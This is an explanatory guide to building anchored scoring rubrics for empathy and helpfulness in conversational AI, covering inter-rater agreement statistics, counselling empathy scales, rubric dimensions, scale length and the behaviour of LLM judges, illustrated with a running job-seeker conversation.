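# Designing Anchored Scoring Rubrics for Empathy and Helpfulness in Conversational AI

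## What an anchored rubric is and how agreement between raters is measured

An anchored rubric is a scoring guide that defines every score on a scale in writing, usually with a description of a sentence or two and one or more example responses. Teachers mark essays with rubrics, and counselling researchers have used them to rate therapists since the 1960s. Developers of conversational AI now use them to score qualities of a chatbot's replies that can't simply be counted, such as empathy and helpfulness. The rubric is meant to help two people, or a person and a model, give the same reply the same score for the same reasons.

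Without a guide, raters often mean different things by the same score. Suppose a user writes to a chatbot: "I didn't get the job. That's the fourth this year, and my partner has stopped asking how it went." The chatbot answers that it is sorry to hear this, that job hunting can be hard, and that asking the employer for feedback might help. Three people rate the answer for empathy from 1 to 5. Anna thinks it is fine and gives it a 3, the score she uses for a reply with nothing wrong in it. Ben thinks it is poor because it ignores what the user said about their partner, but he keeps 1 and 2 for rude replies, so he also gives it a 3. Carla shares Ben's opinion and gives it a 2. Anna and Ben gave the same score despite having different opinions of the answer, while Ben and Carla gave different scores despite having the same opinion.

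For *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) collected 1–5 empathy ratings from three to five people per response. The raters differed widely in their average score and in how much of the scale they used, but they tended to agree on which answers to the same question were more empathetic. The order was probably not hard to see, because GPT-4o had written some of the answers to be empathetic and others not to be. Still, the result suggests that the raters differed more in what they meant by the numbers than in what they perceived.

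Published research on chatbot empathy mostly leaves raters to decide what each score means. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared the two on empathy. Fourteen used unvalidated measures, and eight of those relied on a single question with a 1–5 scale running from something like "not empathetic" to "very empathetic". One study's entire question was the word "Empathy". Another asked how "empathetic or friendly" the response was, which gave raters no clear way to score a reply that was friendly but insensitive. Only three of the 15 reported any reliability testing. Thirteen found chatbots more empathetic than the professionals. That may well be right, but it is hard to know what a score of 4 meant in most of these studies.

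### The parts of a rubric

A rubric is the full set of written instructions that define what raters score, the scale they use, and what each score means. A dimension is one quality that raters score separately, such as validating emotions or giving usable advice. An anchor is anything that fixes the meaning of a score. Some anchors are level descriptors, which describe in words what one score means on one dimension. Others are exemplars, which are real or constructed responses shown to raters as examples of a given score.

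Scales differ in how much of this they carry. A bare numeric scale has the numbers and the name of the dimension, and nothing else. A labelled scale adds words such as "poor", "fair" and "good". That looks like an improvement and perhaps is a small one, but "good" needs as much interpreting as 4 does, so the private meaning has only moved from the number to the adjective. A fully anchored scale has a descriptor for every score, written in terms of what the reply does. (Personnel psychologists developed the same idea for judging job performance, under the name of behaviourally anchored rating scales.)

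For validating emotions, the descriptor for a 3 might be: "acknowledges the user's disappointment, but in words that would suit any bad news." The chatbot's reply about job hunting gets a 3, and a rater can point to the phrase that justifies the score. A 4 might require the reply to address something specific to this user, such as the fourth rejection or the partner's silence. The scale now covers Ben's complaint, so Anna has to decide whether she disagrees with him or just hadn't noticed the problem.

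There is some evidence that people with no special training can use such a scale consistently. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of AI advice, had two lay raters from the online platform Prolific score 191 items on three dimensions, using anchors and worked examples and with a comprehension check. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.89, 0.89 and 0.79. On this statistic, explained below, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The average of their scores matched the study author's scores about as closely. Because the raters got the anchors, examples and check together, we can't tell from these figures which of them produced the agreement.

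### Raters and their usual errors

Raters are either people (experts, crowd workers, sometimes the users themselves) or LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to score responses. An LLM judge receives the rubric and the conversation as text and returns a number. The same statistics measure agreement for both kinds of rater. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items, and used one family of formulas to compute agreement within each group and between the two.

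Several errors turn up often enough to have names:

- Severity is a rater's tendency to score lower than others across the board, and leniency is its opposite.
- Halo is the pull of an overall impression on separate dimensions, as when a rater who likes a reply's tone also marks up its advice.
- Crowding, or central tendency, is the habit of retreating to the middle of the scale when unsure.
- Rater drift is a change over time in how a rater applies an unchanged rubric, which teams catch by having raters re-score a check set, a fixed group of responses with agreed scores.

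Some disagreements are not errors of this sort. *EMPA* (2026), an evaluation of empathy towards users with particular personalities and histories, asked annotators in a pilot to judge replies as if they were those users. Despite written rules, annotators struggled to imagine themselves as an elite climber or a person with a rare disease, and fell back on stereotypes. They disagreed with one another a good deal, and their ratings drifted, which *EMPA* attributes partly to day-to-day mood. It does not treat such ratings as ground truth for small differences between systems. A better descriptor might not have helped, because a reply that comforts one person can strike another as patronising.

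### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings agree. Validity is how far a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. A rubric can be reliable without being valid. For example, suppose a rubric gives a 5 for empathy to any reply containing "I'm so sorry" and a 1 to every other reply. People and LLM judges would agree almost perfectly, but the rubric would rank a stock apology to the job-seeker above a reply that noticed the partner had stopped asking. A lack of agreement also casts doubt on validity, because if two raters' scores are unrelated, they cannot both reflect the reply's empathy.

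In *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems*, Concannon and Tomalin (2023) distinguish inherent empathy, an individual's actual capacity, from perceived empathy, which an observer attributes to them. They argue that even in people, researchers can only estimate inherent empathy through perceived empathy. A rubric for chatbot replies therefore scores perceived empathy, whether or not the chatbot has any inherent empathy. Concannon and Tomalin also found no widely accepted method for scoring perceived empathy in dialogue systems, so there is no agreed standard for validating a new rubric. This is partly why people who build rubrics spend much of their effort on reliability, which they can compute without such a standard.

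### Three ways to measure agreement

The obvious measure of agreement is the share of responses to which two raters give the same score. However, raters will sometimes match by chance, especially if both use only two or three of the available scores. This measure also ignores the size of a disagreement, so a 3 and a 4 count the same as a 1 and a 5.

Weighted kappa deals with both. It measures agreement between two raters beyond chance and counts large disagreements more heavily; in the quadratic version, the weight is the square of the difference. Take ten responses that two raters have scored from 1 to 5:

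| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Rater B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The raters match exactly on 7 of the 10. The squared differences add up to 3, so their mean is 0.30.

The next step is to find what that mean would be if the raters kept their scoring habits but paid no attention to which response they were scoring. Pair each of A's ten scores with each of B's ten, which makes 100 pairs, and average the squared differences. The answer is 2.78. (A shortcut gives the same figure: add the variance of A's scores, 1.56, the variance of B's, 1.21, and the square of the gap between their averages, 0.01.) Kappa is then one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement:

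κ = 1 − 0.30 / 2.78 = 0.89

Kappa depends heavily on the weights. Unweighted kappa, which treats all disagreements alike, is only 0.62 on the same scores, given an observed agreement of 0.70 and a chance agreement of 0.22. To interpret a reported kappa, readers therefore need to know which weights the paper used.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) starts from a different question: what share of the variation in scores comes from the responses themselves, and not from raters or error? Li and colleagues write each score as a sum of four parts,

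score = overall mean + effect of the response + effect of the rater + leftover error

and estimate how much each part varies. A severe rater shows up as a negative rater effect. The absolute-agreement form of the ICC counts variation between raters against the result; other forms leave it out. For the ten responses above, the absolute-agreement ICC for a single rater is 0.90, close to the weighted kappa. There is also a version for the average of several raters, which usually comes out higher because individual quirks partly cancel.

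How much the choice of form can matter is clear from a constructed example by Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*. Three judges rate ten counsellors on a nine-point empathy scale. The second judge is always exactly two points above the first, and the third two points above the second. They put the counsellors in the same order and never once give the same score. If one ignores the differences in severity, the ICC is 1.00. If one counts them as error, it is .18. (Even that second figure depends on the formula. The one that Li and colleagues use also penalises severity, and it gives 0.36 on these ratings.)

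Tinsley and Weiss use "reliability" to mean that raters' relative scores are consistent, even if one rater is harsher than another, and "agreement" to mean that their scores match exactly. Which one a project needs depends on how it uses the scores. If the same judges rate everything and the project ranks the results by their average score, a consistently harsh judge doesn't change the ranking. But if one rater scores all the replies from a company's old model and a more lenient rater scores all the replies from its new one, the new model can appear better even when it isn't.

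Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. This makes it suitable for crowd work, where forty people may each have scored a different handful of replies. Expected disagreement is estimated from all the raters' scores pooled together. With squared differences, alpha for the ten responses is also 0.90. The three statistics are nearly equal here because the two raters have almost the same average score and neither skipped a response.

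### Why "substantial agreement" means little

Many papers describe kappa values in words. By a common convention, 0.20 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.40 to 0.60 is "moderate", and anything higher is "substantial". *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) classified agreement on 21 components of empathic communication this way, with nine substantial, six moderate and six fair. It also called the mapping inherently arbitrary, and preferred to compare crowd workers and LLMs with the level of agreement that experts reached on the same material.

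Their caution was justified, because 0.60 has no special mathematical significance and the cut-offs ignore the consequences of a wrong score. The same raters' kappa can also fall in different bands depending on what they rate. For example, if two raters score ten mostly decent replies, each might give nine 4s and one 5, but give the 5 to different replies. They would match on 8 of the 10, more than the 7 in the example above, and never differ by more than a point. Yet their weighted kappa would be −0.11, slightly worse than chance, because the replies varied too little to show whether the raters agree on differences in quality.

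Tinsley and Weiss describe the same problem and suggest having the judges rate a sample that is known to vary. This is good advice for rating current chatbots, whose replies to a sad message may well be uniformly polite. A kappa is easier to interpret when it is reported with the weights, the spread of scores, and the kappa that experienced raters reach on the same responses.

### Scoring empathy by levels

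In the 1960s the psychologist Charles Truax devised the Accurate Empathy Scale. Raters used it to place recorded therapy on one of nine levels, each with its own description. Carl Rogers quotes two of these descriptions in *Empathic*. At Stage 1 the therapist seems unaware of even the client's most conspicuous feelings, and may be bored or busy giving advice. At Stage 8 the therapist voices meanings "of which the client is scarcely aware", and does so tentatively enough that mistakes are not jarring.

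Robert Carkhuff, who had worked with Truax, cut the levels to five in 1969. *The Relationship Between Self-Concept and Empathic Communicative Ability* (Chovanetz, 1973) reproduces them in full. Each level compares the helper's response with what the client has just expressed. At level 3 the response is "essentially interchangeable" with the client's statement, meaning that it carries the same feeling and meaning. Responses at lower levels subtract from the statement, and those at higher levels add to it. For the job-seeker, "Have you updated your CV?" would be a 1. "Four rejections, and now your partner doesn't even ask. That's disheartening" is roughly a 3. "It sounds as if you're having to carry this by yourself now" goes further than the user did and, if it is accurate, might earn a 4. Chovanetz also let raters use quarter-points, such as 2.75, which seems finer than five short descriptors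 can support.

This design is attractive because it ties each number to something in the transcript, but raters may not use it that way. In *Counsellor Communication Style as a Determinant of Rater-Perceived Empathy*, Rennie, Burke and Toukmanian copied recordings of 64 counsellors and erased the client's speech from the copies. Four raters scored both versions on Carkhuff's scale. If the levels depend on what the client said, raters should not be able to apply them without hearing the client. Yet the two sets of ratings correlated at .61 when they covered the same stretch of interview, nearly as high as the scale's own reliability would allow. Truax had earlier found a correlation of .68 in a similar test. Rennie and colleagues concluded that raters were responding mainly to the counsellor's style, such as a liking for open questions.

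Rogers knew of an earlier finding like this and welcomed it as a sign that the therapist supplies the empathy and the client does not draw it out. That reading is possible, but for someone designing a rubric, it matters more that raters can agree about something the descriptors never mention. Context does affect some raters, however. Avery, D'Augelli and Danish, in *An Empirical Investigation of the Construct Validity of Empathic Understanding Ratings*, found that experienced raters gave significantly different scores depending on how much of the exchange they heard. A team can run the erasure test on its own rubric with little effort by hiding the user's message and seeing whether the scores change.

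Written levels also did not eliminate differences in how harshly raters scored. The raters in Rennie and colleagues' study came from two training programmes. On the same recordings, one pair averaged 1.67 and the other 2.35, a gap of about two-thirds of a level.

The most similar scale in current use is the empathy score in the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, or MITI, which supervisors and researchers use to check how well clinicians practise motivational interviewing, a style of counselling for people who want to change a behaviour such as drinking. In an earlier manual from CASAA, the addiction research centre at the University of New Mexico, coders scored empathy on seven points. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) uses five, each with a descriptor and a list of typical behaviours. Coders usually listen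 to a random 20-minute segment and give it a single score. They start from a default of 3 and move up or down, which probably encourages some crowding in the middle. They also have to distinguish empathy from sympathy, warmth and support, which a clinician may show without understanding the client.

In paraphrase, the two sets of levels run as follows:

| Score | Carkhuff's scale | MITI 4.2.1 |
|---|---|---|
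| 1 | Ignores what the client expressed, or detracts from it significantly | Gives little or no attention to the client's perspective |
| 2 | Responds to the feeling but loses a noticeable part of it | Makes sporadic efforts to explore the perspective, perhaps inaccurately |
| 3 | Gives back essentially the same feeling and meaning | Tries actively to understand, with modest success |
| 4 | Adds noticeably, a level deeper than the client managed | Makes repeated efforts and understands accurately, but mostly what the client said outright |
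| 5 | Adds significantly, reaching feelings the client could not express | Understands deeply, including what the client means but has not said |

Carkhuff's scale and the MITI both rate empathy on five points. To score 4 or higher on Carkhuff's scale, a counsellor must hear what the client left unsaid, while the MITI requires this only for a 5. A counsellor who accurately reflects what the client said but never goes beyond it therefore scores 3 on Carkhuff's scale and can score 4 on the MITI.

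## Deciding what to rate: breaking empathy and helpfulness into observable parts

Carkhuff's scale and the MITI both produce a single number for empathy. A team building a chatbot rubric has to decide whether one number is enough, how much of the conversation it should cover, and whether to rate the chatbot's words or their effect on the user. These choices are easier to see in a longer conversation, so suppose the job-seeker's continues past the first reply.

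After the chatbot suggests asking the employer for feedback, the user replies: "I asked the last three. Nobody answered." The chatbot's second reply is better: "So you did the sensible thing three times and got silence, and now it's quiet at home too. Would you rather talk about that, or about the next application?" The user picks the application and asks whether it's worth asking for feedback again. In its third reply, the chatbot suggests phoning instead of emailing, and asking only which requirement the user didn't meet.

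### One score or several

The simplest rubric has raters score only how empathetic a reply is, but researchers don't agree on what empathy is. Concannon and Tomalin quote one definition of empathy as feelings such as sympathy and tenderness, and another as mostly understanding. A rater using the first definition would look for warmth in the chatbot's reply, while a rater using the second would check whether it had grasped the problem with the partner.

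Several frameworks avoid this by splitting empathy into parts. EPITOME, developed for peer support on mental health forums, has three. Raters judge whether a reply expresses warmth or concern (emotional reactions), communicates an understanding of the person's experience (interpretations), and tries to find out more about it (explorations). They score each part as no, weak or strong communication. Lend an Ear has six parts, each rated on a five-point scale. Three are desirable (validating emotions, demonstrating understanding and encouraging elaboration), and three are undesirable (giving unsolicited advice, shifting the focus to oneself and dismissing emotions).

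Separate scores can reveal differences that a total would hide. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise comforting an LLM that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job. Some participants got personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched two videos totalling 90 seconds, and a control group got neither. An LLM judge scored their messages on the six Lend an Ear dimensions. Compared with the control group, the videos reduced unsolicited advice by 0.56 standard deviations, about as much as the coach did (0.57). But the coach raised encouraging elaboration by 0.59, and the videos raised it by only 0.20. Short videos seem to be enough to teach people to hold back advice, but people seem to need more help to learn to encourage elaboration.

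Kumar and colleagues also report an overall score from −12 to 12, which adds the three good dimensions and subtracts the three bad ones. The total is convenient but can hide a serious fault. A warm reply that ends by telling the job-seeker to get over it might score 5, 5 and 5 on the good dimensions and 5, 1 and 1 on the bad ones, for a total of 8. A decent reply with nothing wrong in it could also total 8, with 4, 4 and 3 on the good dimensions and 1, 1 and 1 on the bad ones. A team that wants a total should therefore keep the separate scores as well.

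### One reply or the whole conversation

If a chatbot's first reply gives unsolicited advice and its second partly repairs the damage, a rater who scores the whole conversation has to blend the two, and the developers can't tell from the score which reply to fix. In *Towards a Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Empathetic Conversational Systems*, Sesagiri Raamkumar and Loh (2024) recommend rating each response, and propose eight questions for single responses and six for the whole dialogue. They had not yet tried the questions on raters, so it's unclear how well the questions work.

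Some faults only show up over several turns. "That sounds really hard" may be fine once but hollow by the fifth time. In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), eight experienced counsellors played difficult users with Chinese emotional-support chatbots and complained of repetitive validation and template-like phrasing. A rater who sees one reply at a time could easily miss these faults. Yang and colleagues score whole conversations, with separate dimensions for redundancy and for how well the chatbot adapts its strategy.

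A compromise is to score one reply at a time but show raters everything that came before it. Annotators did this for *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA's dataset of rated chatbot replies. The instructions need to be explicit about how the earlier turns count. Partway through, Wang and colleagues had to clarify whether coherence ratings should take those turns into account.

Raters should probably see only the earlier messages when they score a reply. In the job-seeker's conversation, the advice to ask for feedback looks much worse once we know that the user had already tried it three times, but the chatbot couldn't have known that when it gave the advice.

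### Wording, intention or effect

Concannon and Tomalin distinguish assessments by the system itself, by its user, and by an outside observer. They see little value in the system's self-assessment, since developers may have trained it to describe itself as empathetic. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from 2022, called itself empathetic when asked. Either the user or the observer could judge the reply's wording, the intention behind it, or its effect.

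Questions about the supporter's intention are common. Sesagiri Raamkumar and Loh propose that raters judge whether the supporter shows "genuine concern" and is trying to help selflessly. A transcript is poor evidence of intention, even when the supporter is human. Kumar and colleagues found that how empathetic people considered themselves was unrelated to how empathically they wrote, so someone who cares a great deal can write a clumsy message. With a chatbot, it is also unclear what a correct answer would be.

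A reply's effect on the user is arguably what matters most, but it depends on the user as well as the reply. Yang and colleagues include a score for mood improvement, which an LLM judge infers from changes in the user's messages. They tested each chatbot with cooperative and difficult simulated users. GPT-5.4's mood score was 69% lower with the difficult users, while its empathy score was 38% lower. Part of the drop in mood score came from the design, because the program controlling the difficult users' emotions worsened them with a probability of 0.3, regardless of what the chatbot said. Real users can also feel bad for reasons no reply can fix. A team can average this out over many conversations, but it makes the score of any one reply hard to interpret.

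Wording is the only one of the three that a rater can fully see. But as Kumar and colleagues point out, the same phrase can validate one person and patronise another, so raters need to judge the words against what the user wrote. The experiments in which raters scored counsellors without hearing the client suggest that raters won't always do this unprompted. A dimension such as "refers to something specific in the user's message" requires them to check the response against that message.

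### Harmful behaviour as a low score or a separate dimension

Carkhuff's scale runs from responses that detract from what the client said to responses that show deep understanding. A single scale works for replies that are either good or bad, but not for one like "Four rejections is disheartening, though everyone goes through it," which validates the user's disappointment and then dismisses it. The rater has to give it a middle score, the same as a reply that did neither. Lend an Ear allows high scores for both validation and dismissal.

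For the most serious failures, a pass/fail item may work better than a scale. Wang and colleagues had annotators mark each *HelpSteer2* reply as safe or unsafe, separately from the five qualities they scored by degree. With a pass/fail item, a reply that encourages the user to do something dangerous can't earn back the lost points by being fluent and sympathetic.

Excessive validation is harder to assign to a dimension. Matthew Groh, who worked on Lend an Ear, gives an example in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*: "You did everything right, this had nothing to do with you." The job-seeker might like to hear this, but the chatbot has no information about how the interview went. Yang and colleagues created a separate dimension for the problem, with the lowest score for taking the user's side unconditionally. A simpler solution is to define validation narrowly,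 so that a response earns credit for accepting the user's disappointment but not for endorsing claims about the employer. This would probably be enough for the job-seeker's case, but a chatbot whose users often describe one side of a family quarrel may need the extra dimension.

### Which parts experts agree on

Splitting a quality into parts only helps if raters can score the parts consistently. The best evidence comes from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2026). It used 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another responded, 50 from each of four datasets. Each dataset came with its own framework: EPITOME, Lend an Ear, Empathetic Dialogues (three questions, on empathy, relevance and fluency) and Perceived Empathy (nine questions, mostly on how the reply would make its recipient feel).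 Together, the frameworks have 21 sub-components.

Three communication specialists who co-wrote the paper independently scored every conversation, using the framework for the dataset it came from. The study compared their scores with those of crowdworkers and three LLMs: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The median weighted kappa between experts was 0.58 across 21 sub-components and three pairs of experts. The table shows ten of the sub-components. Its last two columns use the median of the experts' scores, and the LLM is Gemini.

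| Sub-component | Framework | Experts with each other (median) | Experts with crowd | Experts with LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | Perceived Empathy | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Explorations | EPITOME | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Shifting focus to oneself | Lend an Ear | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Encouraging elaboration | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Unsolicited advice | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
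| Feeling understood | Perceived Empathy | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Dismissing emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Demonstrating understanding | Lend an Ear | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Validating emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Interpretations | EPITOME | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

The experts agreed most on things they could see in the text, such as questions and advice. They agreed much less on whether a reply showed understanding, which they had to infer. On interpretations, two of the experts agreed with each other at 0.62, while the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. The experts seem to have read the question in two different ways rather than guessed, and a clearer descriptor might settle which reading is correct.

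The experts could probably have done better. They received only a brief overview of each framework and the same short questions as the crowdworkers, whereas communication researchers normally train coders repeatedly until they agree. The paper therefore treats its expert figures as a lower bound, and notes that trained coders using a different scheme for comforting messages have reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73. A dimension with a low kappa in the table needs work, but people may still be able to score it reliably.

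The crowdworkers' median agreement with the experts was 0.33. (The paper's discussion section gives 0.20, but its results table yields 0.33.) They gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 sub-components. The experts marked one supporter's reply, "Yea, we all wish things were different", as dismissive. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed, one called it validating, one said it encouraged elaboration, and one said it demonstrated understanding. The paper suggests that lay raters give credit for good intentions. Their scores were also closer than the experts' to those of the people who had received the replies, which may be relevant.

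Gemini's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, about the same as the experts' agreement with each other. The comparison with the crowd is somewhat tilted in Gemini's favour, because its prompt contained a long guide to empathic communication and three examples that the experts had scored. Even with this help, its agreement on dismissing emotions was only 0.17. An LLM judge would thus be least reliable on one of the behaviours a team most needs to catch.

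### When nine questions amount to one

Feeling understood is an exception to the pattern in the table. No phrase in a reply marks it, yet the experts agreed at 0.60. Their agreement was similar on whether the recipient would feel validated (0.65), affirmed (0.60) or accepted (0.57), probably because these questions all measure nearly the same thing.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* tests for this with the variance inflation factor (VIF), which measures how well the other items in a framework predict a given item:

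VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the item's variation that the other items account for. The VIF is 1 if they account for none of it and rises to 10, a common threshold for serious overlap, if they account for 90%. Eight of the nine Perceived Empathy items had VIFs above 10, as did all three items in Empathetic Dialogues.

So an expert who has answered one of these questions has more or less answered the rest. A halo effect could explain this, or people who feel understood may usually feel validated and accepted too, in which case the ratings are accurate and the items are redundant. Either way, the rater does much more work for little extra information, and an average of the items looks better supported than it is. A useful test before adding a dimension is to try writing a plausible reply that would score high on it and low on the most similar existing one. This is easy for validating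 emotions and encouraging elaboration, but I doubt many people could do it for "affirmed" and "accepted".

### Helpfulness depends on what the user wants

Helpfulness raises the same problems, and it also depends on what the user asked for. In the guidelines for *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues define the top score, a 4, as "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". A reply that missed the essence of what the user wanted gets a 0. In one of their examples, a user asks a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets a 4 for helpfulness, and "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets a 3. Both get full marks for correctness, but the user had asked for one word.

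Annotators eventually agreed well on this definition. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified edge cases, removed unreliable annotators, and kept only the three closest ratings of up to five per reply. It reached 0.791 when they also dropped replies whose remaining ratings were more than two points apart. By then they had discarded about half of all annotations. The clearer guidelines probably helped, but some of the improvement came from removing ratings that disagreed.

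The helpfulness scores also correlated at 0.943 with the correctness scores, which alone gives a VIF of 9 by the formula above. This is unsurprising for factual questions, since a wrong answer is rarely helpful. But it means that raters learned to treat helpfulness largely as correctness, which is not much use for a message like the job-seeker's, where there is hardly anything to be correct about.

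*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor dataset, which keeps almost the same definitions on a scale from 1 to 5. It renames the helpfulness dimension "Helpfulness/Overall" and bases it on every other rating, along with anything else that matters. The result is an overall rating of the reply, which is a poor choice for a rubric meant to rate qualities separately. The guidelines also tell annotators to skip requests for high-risk advice, such as what to do when feeling depressed or suicidal. This is understandable, but it leaves the definition untested on requests for help from people in distress.

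Yang and colleagues define helpfulness more narrowly, as addressing the user's problem or request with "useful and actionable content". They score it separately from empathy, mood improvement and safety. Vague suggestions get a 2, and clear ones that the user can act on get a 4. If the chatbot had answered the job-seeker's first message with a five-step plan for getting feedback from employers, that reply could well have earned a 4. But counsellors in the same study complained of chatbots that offer a little empathy and then rush into advice. Yang and colleagues added a dimension called guided exploration to catch this, and the five-step plan would get a 1 on it.

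The job-seeker's first message doesn't include a request, and the user may want company or practical help, or may not know yet. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the *HelpSteer3-Preference* guidelines that the best response is sometimes a clarifying question, and the chatbot's second reply contains one. Once the user has chosen to talk about the next application, advice is welcome, and a third reply that offered only sympathy would be unhelpful. The same suggestion can therefore be a fault in the first reply and a strength in the third. A rubric can handle this with two questions: had the user asked for advice or accepted an offer of it, and if so, was the advice any good?

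### The dimensions for the job-seeker's conversation

The list below has six dimensions. Five come from Lend an Ear, and the sixth covers advice that the user wants. The list omits shifting the focus to oneself because a chatbot seldom has personal troubles to bring up, but a team whose chatbot plays a human companion should add it back. There is no overall score for empathy or helpfulness, and raters record safety separately as pass or fail.

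| Dimension | What raters look for | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Validating emotions | Words that accept the user's disappointment, without endorsing claims the chatbot can't check | It is central to comforting someone, and the low agreement among experts (0.39) shows that it needs careful descriptors |
| Demonstrating understanding | Details from the user's messages, such as the fourth rejection or the partner's silence | The first reply missed the partner entirely, and looking for details gives raters something visible to judge |
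| Encouraging elaboration | Questions that invite the user to say more | Experts score it consistently, and it is how the chatbot finds out what the user wants |
| Giving unsolicited advice | Suggestions made before the user has asked for any or accepted an offer | It is the main fault in the first reply, and a definition of helpfulness based on actionable content would reward it |
| Giving usable advice | Specific steps that suit what the user has said, scored only when the user wants advice | It is most of what helpfulness means in the third reply |
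| Dismissing emotions | Phrases that minimise the problem or tell the user to move on | A warm reply can still do this, and a single scale would hide it |

Raters leave the usable advice score blank for the first two replies, since a low score would penalize the chatbot for holding back. Krippendorff's alpha allows missing scores. The experts' 0.77 for practical advice is only partly reassuring about this dimension, because they judged how much practical support a reply gave, not whether it would work. Raters need to know something about how recruiters behave to judge the suggestion about phoning the employer, and the descriptors must specify how much of this knowledge raters are expected to have.

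## Choosing the number of points and how to label them

Each of the six dimensions for the job-seeker's conversation now needs a scale. A scale combines several choices, such as how many points it has and which number it starts from, and some of them change the scores that raters give to the same replies. Copying a scale from an earlier project can therefore affect the results, though it often does little harm.

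### How many points

Most of the evidence comes from survey research, where people usually rate their own attitudes. Krosnick and Presser (2009) review several decades of it in *Question and Questionnaire Design*. They find no standard scale length in use, but the results on reliability are fairly consistent. Scales with two or three points are less reliable than longer ones, and the gains level off after about seven. They conclude that seven points is probably best in many cases.

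Short scales lose information that raters have. In one study from the review, Komorita recoded ratings from a six-point scale into two categories, and reliability fell from 0.83 to 0.71. Long scales include distinctions that people don't make. Hardly anyone could say what separates a 76 from a 77 on a 101-point scale. When Matell and Jacoby gave participants scales of up to 19 points, the participants used only about half the points on the longer ones. McKelvie had people mark a position on a line and then show how unsure they were of it. The size of the uncertainty they marked implied that they were distinguishing about five levels.

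In 1939, Champney and Marshall ran the experiment most like an anchored rubric. Judges marked positions on a nine-centimetre line on which sentences defined five, six or seven places. The researchers then divided the line into different numbers of equal parts and measured the correlation between two items about sociability. It was 0.56 with two parts, 0.70 with nine and 0.74 with 18, and it hardly rose after that. So judges may be able to rate between written anchors with some consistency. This lends some support to Chovanetz's quarter-points, although a halo effect would also raise the correlation between two such similar items.

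Unlike a survey scale, a rubric needs a written descriptor for every level. Six dimensions need 30 descriptors with five levels each, and 42 with seven. The extra descriptors are also the hardest to write. For validating emotions, a generic acknowledgement earns a 3 and a specific one earns a 4. A level between them would need a descriptor like "in slightly less general words", which gives raters nothing to look for. Five levels is therefore a sensible choice for a first draft, even though the survey evidence somewhat favours seven.

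### How the range affects LLM judges

An LLM judge can return a number on any scale, so a wide range takes no extra work. Li and colleagues tested whether a wide range helps by having twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students used each scale in a separate session, about a week or more apart, to make them less likely to remember their earlier scores. The table shows the absolute-agreement ICC between the students' average score and the models' average score.

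| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| 25 from MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Over all the items, agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, with 0–100 close behind and 0–10 lowest, so agreement did not fall steadily as the range grew. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers to general requests and the part of the study most similar to the job-seeker's conversation, agreement was highest on 0–10. But with only 25 items, an ICC near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.15, so the MT-Bench figures are too noisy to show which range is best for chat.

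The study is also weaker evidence about rubrics than it first appears. Raters could give fractional scores on every range, such as 3.7 on 0–5, so Li and colleagues were comparing numeric ranges rather than numbers of levels. They also did not test a 1–5 scale with a descriptor at each level. The closest was the MT-Bench prompt, which split the range into five bands labelled from "Poor" to "Excellent".

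In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 ranges, some ordinary (0–10) and some deliberately strange (0.74–1.48), then converted all the scores to a 0–100 scale. Compared with scores on 0–5, 14.2% of scores on the other ranges differed by more than 10 points, which is half a point on the 0–5 scale. Differences this large were more common on tasks that call for judgment, such as rating writing (19.9%), than on tasks with checkable answers (11.8%). Scores also differed between ordinary ranges. On Arena-Hard, a set of challenging user requests, the same answers averaged 97.4 out of 100 when scored on 0–5 and 93.3 when scored on 0–10.

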